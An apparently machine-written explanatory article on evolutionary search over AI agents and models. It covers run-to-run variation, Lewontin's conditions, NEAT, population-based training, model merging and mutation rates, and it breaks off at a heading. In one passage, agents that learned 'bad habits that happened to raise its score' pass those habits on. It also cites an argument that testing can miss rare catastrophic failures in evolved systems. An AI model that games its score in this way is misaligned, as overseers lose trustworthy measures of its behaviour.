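# Variation and selection in evolved populations of AI agents

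## Exact copies, evolved variants and what makes a population evolve

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by calling a trained model, usually a large language model, and using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. The code, prompts and tools around the model are called the scaffold. Most agents in use are exact copies, with the same weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model), scaffold and instructions as thousands of others. In evolutionary search, a program instead copies some agents, changes the copies, scores them on a task and uses the better ones as parents for the next round. After many rounds, it has a population whose members differ and pass on their differences. The method takes its vocabulary and part of its theory from evolutionary biology.

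### Why exact copies behave differently

A developer trains a model once and then copies the resulting file. Copying almost never introduces errors, so every running instance has the same weights, but the instances still behave differently.

Part of the difference comes from sampling. At each step a language model produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the serving software draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, yet in practice copies can still answer differently. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this remaining variation mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant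 digits, for example, 1230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1250. Serving software processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the order of additions changes with the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different numbers on a busier server, and occasionally a different token becomes the most likely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version of the serving engine SGLang whose results do not depend on the batch, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This version also accepts a seed for each request, which makes output reproducible even above temperature 0.

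That fixes the output for a given input, but copies of an agent also get different inputs. One might get a tidy spreadsheet and another a web page that fails to load. Everything an agent has already read and written is also part of the input to its next step, so a small early difference can grow.

Differences in performance between exact copies have been measured fairly well for coding agents. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times per combination, on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. An unchanged agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the spread. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The best performer, Devstral-2, solved 63.5% of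 tasks in an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2% of tasks at least once and 49.1% every time. If five exact copies each attempted every task, some would therefore succeed and others fail on about 27% of the tasks.

Scores on a single task can vary much more. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work in commercial web software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three of its runs. With only three runs on one task, this shows how large such swings can be but gives little evidence of how common they are. The problem also affects stronger models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Part of their reliability score measures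 how consistent outcomes are on a task, using (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. It equals 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and 0 for one that succeeds half the time.

Descendants inherit none of these differences. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' set-ups, the coding model DeepSWE-preview scored between 28.8% and 32.4% over ten runs, with a mean of 31.4%. If a search program mistook the ten runs for ten different agents and copied the one that scored 32.4%, the copies should average 31.4% again, because the program copied only the weights and scaffold, which were the same in all ten runs. A variant, by contrast, differs from its parent in something that its own descendants can inherit. The designer partly decides which differences are inherited. If the search also copies the notes that an agent wrote during its run, the offspring inherit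 any lucky discovery in those notes, which is one reason why designing a search starts with choosing what to copy.

### Variation, heredity and unequal reproduction

The biologist Richard Lewontin gave the usual statement of what evolution by selection requires in *The Units of Selection* (1970). He listed three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in those rates. He did not specify a mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through genes or culture.

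His examples include experiments on bare RNA molecules in a test tube with a copying enzyme. One mutant RNA resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original type every 4.1, so the mutant takes over. Without it, both doubled every 1.0 minutes, so their proportions do not change, even though the two types differ and each produces its own kind. Whether a population meets the condition of unequal reproduction therefore depends on both the population and its environment.

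The arithmetic is easy to follow with agents. Take 100 of them, 50 of type A and 50 of type B. Each A leaves two offspring, each B leaves one, every offspring has its parent's type, and the parents then retire. The next generation has 100 A's and 50 B's, so A's share has risen from 50% to 67%. In general, if p is A's share and w_A and w_B are the numbers of offspring per agent, the new share is

p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B).

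Random trimming back to 100 agents after each round leaves the expected share as it is. Taking away one condition at a time gives the following shares of type A:

| Case | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions hold | 50% | 67% | 80% | 89% |
| No variation: all 100 agents are A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| No heredity: a coin toss sets each offspring's type | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
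| Equal reproduction: every agent leaves two | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Leaky heredity: one offspring in five has the other type | 50% | 60% | 65% | 67% |

The row without variation describes exact copies. Even if one copy leaves fifty offspring and another leaves none, the next generation is the same as the last. The row without heredity describes the search program that selected a lucky run. The two 50% rows give expected values. In a real population of 100, the share changes by chance, a process called drift, and can change a lot over many generations. In the last row, selection still works, but A's share levels off near 69%, where copying errors turn A's into B's as fast as unequal reproduction adds A's.

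Lewontin later called the conditions "necessary as well as sufficient" (1985, reproduced in the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*), which slightly overstates the case. Godfrey-Smith (2007) compared the standard wordings in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* and found counterexamples, several of which have close parallels in agent search.

He pointed out that some trait has to be heritable, but fitness itself need not be. If tall individuals leave more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation is taller even if height no longer affects how many offspring they leave. Similarly, if a designer changes the test after the first round, agents suited to the old test have already left more offspring, so their habits are now common whether or not the new test rewards them.

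Heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than two individuals picked at random from different generations, so a search can rewrite much of an agent's code at every step and still meet the condition. Variation does not have to be random either. Changes aimed at improvement qualify, though Godfrey-Smith added that selection may then explain less of the outcome. In searches where a language model proposes the changes, a good result is partly due to the model's proposals.

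In his other awkward case, every individual leaves exactly two offspring, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. Starting with 50 of each, there are 200 A's and 100 B's after two days, so A's share is again 67%. A search that lets agents reproduce as soon as their tests are over gives the same advantage to those that finish quickly, even if its designer never meant to reward speed.

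Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list replication, heredity, variation and selection as the conditions for evolution, and argue that regulators need a reproducible way to tell when an AI deployment meets enough of them to warrant controls. Using the table above, regulators could first check whether the running agents differ, whether their successors keep the differences, and whether some agents leave more successors than others. A company running a million exact copies would not meet the first of these criteria, even if the number of copies were growing quickly.

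### The terms and the basic loop

The genotype is the information that passes from parent to offspring: weights, code, prompts or settings, depending on the search. The phenotype is what the agent does when it runs. One genotype can produce many phenotypes, as the repeated runs above show, and a search can score only the phenotype. A mutation is a change to a genotype during copying. Crossover makes one offspring from parts of two or more parents, such as the prompt of one and the tool code of another. A lineage is an agent and its descendants.

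Fitness is the number of descendants that a variant leaves. In a designed search it depends on the score, but an agent with the top score still has a fitness of zero if it is never chosen as a parent. Selection pressure is how strongly a higher score raises the chance of becoming a parent. In the example, each A left twice as many offspring as each B. A's share would have risen from 50% to about 52% in one generation if each A had left only 1.1 times as many, and to 100% if the B's had left none.

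With these terms the loop is short:

1. Set up a first population, often from one working agent and some altered copies of it.
2. Run each agent on the test tasks and record a score.
3. Choose parents, with a better chance for higher scores.
4. Copy the parents' genotypes.
5. Change the copies by mutation, crossover or both.
6. Decide which old and new agents stay, and go back to step 2 until the results are good enough or the budget runs out.

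Many searches also keep an archive of earlier agents that step 3 can still draw from. Steps 4 and 5 separate the loop from plain filtering. Deleting the worst agents also raises the average score, but deletion alone can never produce an agent better than the best one in the first population. Godfrey-Smith discussed such culling as a borderline case.

Whoever runs the search decides every step. Eiben, Kernbach and Haasdijk (2012), in *Embodied artificial evolution*, described this as the distinctive feature of evolution in a computer, where experimenters can design and manipulate every component. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and control which agents reproduce. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment that nobody directs, as it might with programs that copy themselves.

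The loop dates from the 1960s, when Lawrence Fogel in the United States developed evolutionary programming, at first with small state machines as the individuals. In Germany, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel developed evolution strategies, which mutate lists of real numbers and let the size of the mutations evolve along with the solutions. John Holland's genetic algorithms used strings of bits and made crossover central, and genetic programming later used whole computer programs as its individuals. Neuroevolution applied the loop to neural networks. Early systems in the 1990s evolved connection weights and, in some cases, network structure. NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, labelled each structural change with its origin so that networks with different structures could still be crossed. Around 2017, researchers at Uber reported that simple versions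 of neuroevolution could compete with gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that developers still use to train most networks. Much of the newer work on agents leaves the weights unchanged and evolves the prompts and code around a finished model.

### What one agent's record shows about the next

Running a hundred exact copies of an agent once each gives a hundred measurements of the same agent. Each run is evidence about every copy, including those not yet started, as long as the tasks and conditions stay comparable. If the agents are variants, each run measures a different agent, and its result cannot simply be assumed to hold for the others.

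Experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues show that a small change in an agent's genotype can produce a large change in its phenotype. They did not run an evolutionary search, but the agents they compared differ in the same ways that a search alters its agents. With the same weights, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in one scaffold and 34.9% in the other. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when the temperature, a single number in the settings, went from 1.0 to 0. Run-to-run noise in these set-ups had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 1.5 points, so neither gap is due to chance.

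DeepSWE-preview is also a descendant of an older model, Qwen3-32B, which its developers trained further on coding tasks. At temperature 0, it beat its parent by 4.0 points in the simpler scaffold but trailed it by 3.1 points in the other, the one it was trained in. Testing the two models in only one scaffold would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other scaffold.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) make a stronger claim in *Reply to Boudry*, part of the debate on evolvable AI, meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will inevitably judge increasingly complex systems by their phenotype, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and by itself it applies equally to ordinary models, whose developers also rely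 heavily on running them to find out what they do. But evidence is harder to accumulate for evolved populations. A developer can test the same weights for months to look for rare failures, whereas a search replaces its agents every round, so much of the evidence about the old agents no longer applies.

The heredity that lets a population evolve also makes offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble unrelated agents, so a parent's record is a reasonable first guess about its offspring. The accuracy of that guess depends on what the search copies from the parent and how much it changes in the copy.

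## Deciding what is inherited and how it is copied

The designer of a search decides which parts of an agent belong to the genotype and how the search copies them. Everything else should stay fixed. For example, a search might evolve only the prompts and code around a model that it calls over the internet. If the provider replaces the model halfway through, every agent changes, and new scores are no longer comparable with old ones.

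| Form of copying | What offspring receive | What it preserves | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copying | The parent's whole genotype | Everything that worked | Nothing new appears |
| Copying with mutation | The same genotype with some changes | Most of the parent's behaviour | A change breaks something that worked |
| Crossover | Parts of two or more parents | Useful parts from separate lineages | The parts do not fit together |
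| Copying learned weights | Settings and the results of training | Training already paid for | Faults and lucky finds spread too |
| Merging models | A mixture of several models' weights | Skills of several specialists | Skills weaken or conflict |
| Self-copying | Whatever the program's own copying code writes | Depends on that code | Reproduction itself changes |

Unchanged copying cannot improve a population by itself, but many searches use it to avoid losing their best agents between rounds, a practice called elitism. Copying with mutation produces new agents but cannot combine improvements from separate lineages. If one agent has a better search tool and another has a better prompt, a descendant of the first can get the better prompt only if mutation happens to produce it again. Crossover can give both to one offspring in a single step.

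### Crossover and the order of hidden units

Crossing a prompt with a piece of tool code is fairly simple because each part has a known role, but a neural network's weights have no labels showing what each one does. For example, two small networks might both compute the absolute value of a number x. Each has two hidden units between its input and output. A hidden unit multiplies x by its incoming weight, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs.

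| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent A | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| Parent B | −1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Offspring with unit 1 from A and unit 2 from B | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Offspring with the average of both parents' weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both parents are perfect and differ only in the order of their hidden units, yet both offspring fail. The first offspring has two units for positive numbers and none for negative ones, and in the second, the weights cancel out. A layer of ten different hidden units can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 orders without changing what the network computes, so two separately trained networks will almost never have their units in the same order.

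Stanley and Miikkulainen's NEAT records where each part of a network came from. Its genotype is a list of connections, each with a weight and an innovation number. All networks start from the same minimal structure, usually without hidden units. When a mutation adds a connection, or splits an existing one to insert a unit, the program gives each new connection the next unused number. Offspring inherit these numbers, which are therefore called historical markings. If the same structural change appears twice in one generation, the matching connections get the same number.

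To cross two networks, NEAT lines up their connections by number. If parent A has connections 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, parent B has 1, 2, 3 and 5, and A has the higher score, the offspring takes each weight for connections 1 to 3 from A or B at random. It takes 4 and 6 from A, the fitter parent, and leaves out 5. Hidden units that both parents inherited from a common ancestor therefore line up, wherever they are in each network. But the numbers record only descent. If two lineages independently evolve units that do the same job, NEAT treats them as different parts, and an offspring can still end up with a poor combination.

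NEAT was designed for small networks that grow one connection at a time. For large networks with a fixed structure, one remedy is to renumber one parent's hidden units to match the other's. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) tested this on small image classifiers by measuring how much higher the error was for the average of two networks than for the networks themselves. When the two networks had been trained on the same task from different random starts, renumbering cut the extra error from 0.04 to 0.001. When they had learned contradictory labels for the same images, renumbering only cut it from 0.502 to 0.497, because one network cannot give both labels to the same image.

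The other remedy is to start both parents from the same trained network, so that their units begin in the same order. *EvoPref* (2026), which applies evolution to small sets of added weights, cites earlier evidence that networks with a shared starting point are connected by a straight line of good solutions. The average of two such networks lies on that line. Most work on merging language models relies on a shared starting point.

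### Copying what a parent has learned

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent before a search scores them, so the designer has to decide whether offspring start from the parent's trained weights or from scratch. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, copied the trained weights. Their method trains many networks side by side and adjusts settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. One common version works as follows:

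1. Start a population of networks with different random weights and settings.
2. Train each by gradient descent, using its own settings.
3. After a fixed amount of training, rank the networks by recent performance.
4. If a network is in the bottom 20%, pick one at random from the top 20% and copy its weights and settings over the weak network's own.
5. Multiply each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, chosen at random.
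6. Continue training from the copied weights.

In a population of 40 networks, the bottom eight would each copy one of the top eight. Mutation would then change a copied learning rate of 0.001 to 0.0012 or 0.0008. Each network can go through steps 3 to 5 when it is ready, without waiting for the others. Mutation changes only the settings, and gradient descent trains the weights.

This is Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring receive what a parent learned during its own run. It is named after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who believed that organisms pass on characteristics they acquire in life. If step 4 copied only the settings and gave the offspring new random weights, the offspring might inherit the ability to learn well but would have to learn everything again.

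Population-based training outperformed random search with the same number of networks. Average performance rose from 93% to 106% of the human level on a set of 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on StarCraft II mini-games. Jaderberg and colleagues also tried copying only the weights or only the settings. On one maze task with 20 networks, copying both scored 96.1, settings alone 81.5 and weights alone 74.2, compared with 82.2 for random search. But on another task, copying weights alone did slightly better than copying both (56.0 against 53.2).

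Part of the benefit comes from luck. A game-playing agent that happens to find a reward can learn from it, and copying then spreads the discovery to other agents. The lucky coding runs in the previous section did not change the weights, so their offspring had nothing to inherit. Here, learning from a lucky find changes the weights, so offspring inherit what the agent learned, including any bad habits that happened to raise its score.

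Copying whole networks also allows one lineage to take over. In the Atari and image-generation experiments, all the final networks descended from a single initial one. Each network copies from only one other, so the number of surviving lineages can fall but never rise. Getting stuck affected small populations most. With ten networks, population-based training did no better than random search on the Atari game Amidar (1,511 points against 1,742), but with 80 it did much better (3,018 against 2,055).

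Frequent copying also favours quick gains. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) notes that good hand-tuned schedules often keep the learning rate high for much of training before reducing it. A network whose learning rate drops early may perform better at the next comparison and have its weights copied, even if one that kept its rate high for longer would have overtaken it later.

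Offspring that keep learning new tasks can also lose old skills, because new training can overwrite them. Gilestro trained lineages of a small language model in which each child continued from its parent's adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a model whose other weights stay fixed. Each child trained on 300 examples of a new skill and 150 examples of skills its lineage already had. Accuracy on the first skill did not fall over six generations, going from 0.85 to 0.88 in the lineages that were not forced to merge. The experiment did not vary the number of old-skill examples, so it does not show how few would have been enough.

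A search can also pass on learned behaviour without copying weights, by training offspring on a parent's output. This is much less faithful than copying the weights. If one in every 1,000 of the parent's outputs shows some skill, a sample of 200 outputs will contain no example of it about 82% of the time. Gilestro trained an image generator on handwritten digits, then trained each new generation on the previous one's drawings. Within fifteen generations, only one of the thirty kinds of digit was left. Adding about 10% real digits in each generation kept all thirty.

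### Merging whole models

Merging combines the weights of several trained models into one model, usually without any further training. In the simplest version, each new weight is a weighted average of the parents' corresponding weights. A common alternative works with the changes that training made to a shared base model. If θ_base is the base and θ_k is a model trained from it, the difference τ_k = θ_k − θ_base is called a task vector, and the merged model is

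θ_new = θ_base + Σ λ_k·τ_k,

where λ_k sets how strongly parent k contributes. Suppose that a weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.56 in a maths model and 0.48 in a Japanese model. The changes are +0.06 and −0.02. With both λ's at 1, the merged weight is 0.54.

People long chose these contributions by trial and error. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI (2024) used an evolutionary search instead. They merged a Japanese language model with two English maths models, all trained from the same base. The search kept these parents fixed and evolved only the recipe. For each parent, one number set what share of its changes from the base to keep, and another set how heavily to weight them. The genotype was therefore only six numbers, although each merged model had about seven billion weights. After 1,000 trials on maths problems translated into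 Japanese, the best recipe produced a model that solved 52.0% of a separate set of Japanese problems, compared with 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0% for its parents.

These figures overstate the gain in mathematics, because an answer counted only if the final number was correct and the reasoning was in Japanese. A good English maths model could lose many points for its language alone. Still, the merge was meant to combine the two abilities, and the score depended heavily on how the models were merged. Three standard merging methods with hand-chosen settings scored 0.0%, 4.4% and 35.2%. Training the parents on the same problems reached at most 43.2%.

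Akiba and colleagues also evolved the route that data takes through the layers of two models, without changing the layers' weights. This method reached 36.4% on its own and 55.2% when applied after weight merging. In principle it can combine models with different ancestors, which weight merging cannot easily do. But a layer then receives inputs from another that it was not trained with, and performance fell by more than 20% without evolved scaling of those inputs.

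The parents stayed the same throughout each search, although a merged model could become a parent in a second search, as happened for the 55.2% result. *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, another Sakana AI system, in which the parents can change during a search. M2N2 keeps an archive of models, picks two, and chooses a point at which to split their lists of weights. Before that point, the offspring might get a mixture of 70% parent A and 30% parent B, and after it, 30% A and 70% B. If the offspring beats the worst model in the archive, it enters the archive and can become a parent itself. Over many rounds, the search can divide the weights more finely among the original models than a designer would have specified.

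They crossed a maths specialist with an agent trained for web shopping:

| Model | Maths score | Shopping score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths parent | 74.22 | 0.00 | 37.11 |
| Shopping parent | 6.29 | 88.88 | 47.59 |
| M2N2 offspring | 40.16 | 86.81 | 63.49 |
| Evolved recipe with fixed layer boundaries | 47.19 | 50.93 | 49.06 |

The offspring had the best average, but it lost almost half of the maths parent's score. Without the movable split point, the average was 61.15, so most of the offspring's lead over the parents did not depend on that feature. Abrantes and colleagues left out mutation for the language models because random changes do not work well on large models, so their search could only recombine what the two original models already contained.

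The AC/DC system in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) does include mutation. It crossed models by mixing their task vectors, then added noise to selected components of the offspring's weight matrices. Some offspring produced gibberish, so a second language model checked sample answers, and the search discarded models whose answers were incoherent. The aim was a group of models with complementary skills, scored by coverage, the share of questions that at least one member answers correctly.

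Groups of eight evolved models beat a single much larger model by about 10% on average, but they had eight attempts at each question and the large model had one. In a fairer comparison, with eight attempts by one of the ordinary models, the average gain was only about 2%. Most of that came from one model family, DeepSeek, which gained 7.0%. The three Qwen families gained about 0.4% on average, and one of them did slightly worse than the comparison. Evolution added some useful variety in these experiments, but much less than readers might infer from the 10% figure.

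*EvoGM* (2026) takes a similar approach. It trains a generator to propose merging recipes and uses the best merged models as parents for the next round. Evolution may be unnecessary when only a few mixing weights need to be set. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past trials to choose the next one, can then get competitive results with far fewer evaluations.

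Repeated merging is also riskier than a single merge. In Gilestro's language-model population, three lineages each learned a new skill every generation. When every lineage had to merge with another each generation, accuracy over all six skills fell from 0.65 to 0.27, while lineages that never merged finished at 0.80. Letting a lineage keep its unchanged parent whenever no merge scored higher prevented the collapse, with a final accuracy of 0.79, and stopping all merging after the second generation also prevented it. In this experiment, even safe merging led to about the same final accuracy as no merging.

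Researchers only partly understand why merges fail. Abrantes and colleagues warned that merging becomes impractical when models have moved far from their shared base. Gilestro found that distance alone did no harm. Specialists trained for longer on unrelated tasks merged better, but pairs taught to answer the same questions in opposite ways merged badly. However, introducing such a conflict to the lineages earlier or later did not change when the forced merging collapsed, so conflict cannot be the whole explanation. The tests used small networks and adapters, which may never have moved as far apart as two heavily retrained models would.

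Across 39 pairs of specialists, merging tended to do more damage when the parents disagreed on a larger share of questions (rank correlation 0.45). The distance between their weights had no detectable relation to the damage. Measuring disagreement takes little compute and could serve as a check before a merge, but the correlation is too weak to predict individual merges reliably, so the offspring still need testing. If the parents are too different, the search can keep both and send each question to the one trained for it. On a set of hard tasks, this scored 0.50, while merging and the best single specialist each scored 0.41.

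### Programs that copy themselves

In all of these searches, an outside program does the copying. An agent that scores well may become a parent more often, but it has no influence on how it is copied. Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray described in 1991, instead put the copying routine into the genotype.

Ray's digital organisms were short programs in a simple machine language, running in a shared block of memory. Ray wrote the first one by hand. It worked out its length from markers at its beginning and end, requested free memory, copied itself there one instruction at a time and released the copy as a separate program. The system introduced random errors and gave each program processor time. When memory filled up, it removed programs, mostly the oldest and those that made many errors. Programs that left more copies became more common, without anyone scoring them on a task.

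Mutations could change the copying routine, so reproduction itself could evolve. If copying time is proportional to length, a program that loses a tenth of its code can reproduce about 11% more often, as long as it still works. Some programs lost the copying routine altogether. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting each other's memory but let them read and run the code there, so these shorter programs used a neighbour's routine to copy themselves. These parasites could reproduce only while suitable hosts were nearby. Hosts that resisted parasites then spread, followed by programs that turned a parasite's attempt to use their code into extra copies of themselves.

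Ray wrote none of these strategies. They arose because the environment favoured programs that left copies, and programs could change how they copied themselves. When a system outside the agents does the copying, this kind of parasite cannot arise, because an agent without copying code gains nothing by using its neighbour's.

Avida, which Charles Ofria, Chris Adami and Titus Brown began developing in 1993, also uses programs that copy themselves, but gives experimenters more control. Each program has its own protected memory and virtual processor, so in the standard design it cannot run a neighbour's code. It reproduces by running its own copying loop and then dividing. Space is limited, so the offspring usually replaces another program. Experimenters set the chance of an error each time a program copies an instruction, and can reward chosen calculations with extra processor time, which lets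 a program copy itself sooner. This control made Avida suitable for experiments on mutation rates and long-term evolution.

Systems differ in how much control agents have over reproduction. In the more recent Darwin Gödel Machine, coding agents rewrite their own code, while an outside program chooses which agents become parents. By contrast, Eiben and colleagues considered physical systems in which individuals decide when and with whom to reproduce. An ordinary search can fix its population size with one line of code, but they warned that it may be hard to keep a population of robots or bacteria from dying out or growing explosively. Tierra and Avida avoid explosive growth because their programs live in a limited space that the experimenter controls, however much their copying routines evolve.

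## Setting the kind and rate of mutation

Random mutation is the simplest way for a search to produce new variants. The search's designer chooses what a random change looks like, how large it is and how often it happens. With too little change, offspring are almost the same as their parents, and with too much, they lose what made their parents good.

### Random changes for different genotypes

| Genotype | Typical random mutation | What sets its strength |
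|---|---|---|
| String of bits | Flip each bit with a small probability | The probability per bit |
| List of numbers, such as weights | Add normally distributed (Gaussian) noise to each | The standard deviation of the noise, σ |
| Ordered list, such as a sequence of steps | Reverse or rotate part of the list | The length of that part |
| Network structure | Add or remove a connection or unit | How often this happens, and the new part's first weights |

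For a string of L bits, a common mutation rate is 1/L per bit, which gives an average of one change per copy. With 1,000 bits, about 37% of copies are unchanged, 37% have one flipped bit and 26% have two or more.

Gaussian noise makes small changes more often than large ones and is equally likely to raise or lower a number, so mutation alone does not push the population in any direction. But if a setting must lie between 0 and 1, and the program moves any value outside that range to the nearest limit, offspring will pile up at exactly 0 and 1, even if those values are no better than others. Drawing a new value instead avoids the pile-up.

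Structural mutations are harder to keep small, because a new unit can disturb everything after it. To limit this, when NEAT splits a connection to insert a unit, it gives the incoming connection a weight of 1 and the outgoing one the old weight. With the simple hidden units described earlier, a signal of 2 through a connection with weight 0.7 contributes 1.4 both before and after the split, although the new unit would block a negative signal. Random edits to program code usually break it, which is one reason newer searches have language models write the changes.

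### Finding a useful step size

Take an agent with 100 numerical settings that lies a distance of 1 from the best combination, and whose performance falls with distance in every direction. A mutation adds noise with standard deviation σ to each setting. The squared distance then changes from 1 to about

1 − 2σz + 100σ²,

where z is a random number, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that measures how far the step happens to point towards the optimum. Nearly every offspring pays the same penalty of 100σ² for moving at random in all the other directions. An offspring therefore beats its parent only if z is above 50σ. If the search keeps an offspring only when it is better, the results are as follows:

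| σ | Offspring better than the parent | Average progress per offspring |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 48% | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 31% | 0.0020 |
| 0.03 | 7% | 0.0009 |
| 0.1 | Fewer than 1 in a million | Almost 0 |

With very small steps, nearly half the offspring are better than their parent, but they improve by almost nothing. With very large steps, a typical offspring lands 1.4 from the optimum, further away than its parent. The useful range between these extremes is called the evolution window, and it moves during the search. When the agent is only 0.1 from the optimum, every σ in the table must be ten times smaller to give the same percentages, so a step size that worked well at first becomes too large.

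Rechenberg's one-fifth success rule adjusts σ automatically. The program raises σ if more than a fifth of recent offspring beat their parents and lowers it if fewer did. If only 3 of the last 50 succeeded, for instance, the program might multiply σ by 0.85. Rechenberg arrived at one fifth by studying two simple problems, a smooth bowl like the one above, where the best success rate was about 27%, and a narrow corridor, where it was 18%. The rule works less well when scores are noisy. An exact copy of an agent will outscore the original about half the time by luck, so the program may keep raising σ even though nothing is improving.

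In self-adaptation, σ is part of the genotype. The program first multiplies the parent's σ by a random factor close to 1, then uses the new σ to mutate the other numbers. Offspring with an unsuitable σ tend to score badly, so their σ usually disappears with them. But selection acts on σ only through the offspring that σ has just produced. A small σ that gives safe offspring now can spread even if larger steps would lead to better scores later, much as population-based training can favour quick gains.

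More elaborate methods also learn which directions to search in. CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy, keeps a table of how each pair of settings should vary together. That is practical for 100 settings but impossible for seven billion weights. In *Heuristically Adaptive Diffusion‐Model Evolutionary Strategy*, Hartl, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on the genotypes and scores of earlier generations and used it to propose offspring. On a test problem with two peaks that alternated as the highest, their method's population moved to follow the higher peak, while most of the CMA-ES population stayed near one peak. However, each genotype in this test was only two numbers.

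### How much mutation a population can survive

Step size affects how fast a population improves, and the mutation rate limits how much of an improvement the population can keep. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out this limit, called the error threshold, for self-copying molecules.

Suppose the best type of agent leaves s offspring for every one that the other types leave. Its genotype has L sites, each copied wrongly with probability u, and any error removes the advantage. The chance of a perfect copy is (1 − u)^L. If p is the best type's share now, and errors never happen to restore the best type, its share in the next generation is

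p′ = p·s(1 − u)^L / (p·s + 1 − p).

When the best type is rare, the denominator is close to 1, so the type's share is multiplied by s(1 − u)^L each generation. The best type can therefore persist only if

s(1 − u)^L > 1.

Taking logarithms gives ln(s) + L·ln(1 − u) > 0. For small u, ln(1 − u) is approximately −u, so the condition becomes

u < ln(s)/L.

With s = 2 and L = 1,000, the limit is 0.693/1,000, or about 0.0007 per site. Setting p′ equal to p gives the share at which the best type settles, (s(1 − u)^L − 1)/(s − 1), as long as this is positive:

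| Error rate per site | Perfect copies | Perfect offspring per parent, relative to other types | Final share of the best type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 90% | 1.81 | 81% |
| 0.0005 | 61% | 1.21 | 21% |
| 0.001 | 37% | 0.74 | 0% |

In the last row, the best type still has twice as many offspring as the others, but too few of them are perfect copies to replace it. The population survives but loses the genotype that made its best members successful.

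A bigger advantage raises the limit only slightly, because the limit depends on the logarithm of the advantage. If the best type left ten times as many offspring as the others, the limit would rise only to 0.0023. Doubling the number of sites halves the limit. The common rate of 1/L is too high unless s is above about 2.7, but searches that use this rate can still keep their best agents through elitism.

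These figures assume a large population and count only sites where an error matters. If the advantage depends on 200 of the 1,000 sites, the limit is 0.0035. In a small population, drift can eliminate the best type even at a lower error rate.

Types also differ in how well they tolerate mutations, so the one that copies fastest does not always win. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001), Wilke and colleagues tested this with the self-copying programs of Avida. They evolved pairs of populations at lower and higher mutation rates, then made fast-copying programs from the first group compete with slower ones from the second. The faster programs won at low mutation rates, but the slower ones displaced them at high rates because mutations did the slower programs less damage. "Flattest" refers to a landscape in which height represents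 fitness. The fast programs stood on a steep peak, and the slow ones on a lower but flatter hill, where a random step lost little height.

A type that leaves fewer offspring can overtake one that leaves more if mutations damage fewer of its offspring. Suppose a fast type leaves 2 offspring and has 1,000 sites where a mutation does damage, while a slow type leaves 1.5 and has 400 such sites. At an error rate of 0.0001 per site, the fast type leaves 1.81 undamaged offspring on average and the slow type 1.44. At 0.0006, the figures are 1.10 and 1.18, so the slow type takes over. An agent's own score therefore isn't enough to predict whether its lineage will spread. Someone running a search with a high mutation rate should also score a sample of each leading agent's mutated copies.

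### From small networks to language models

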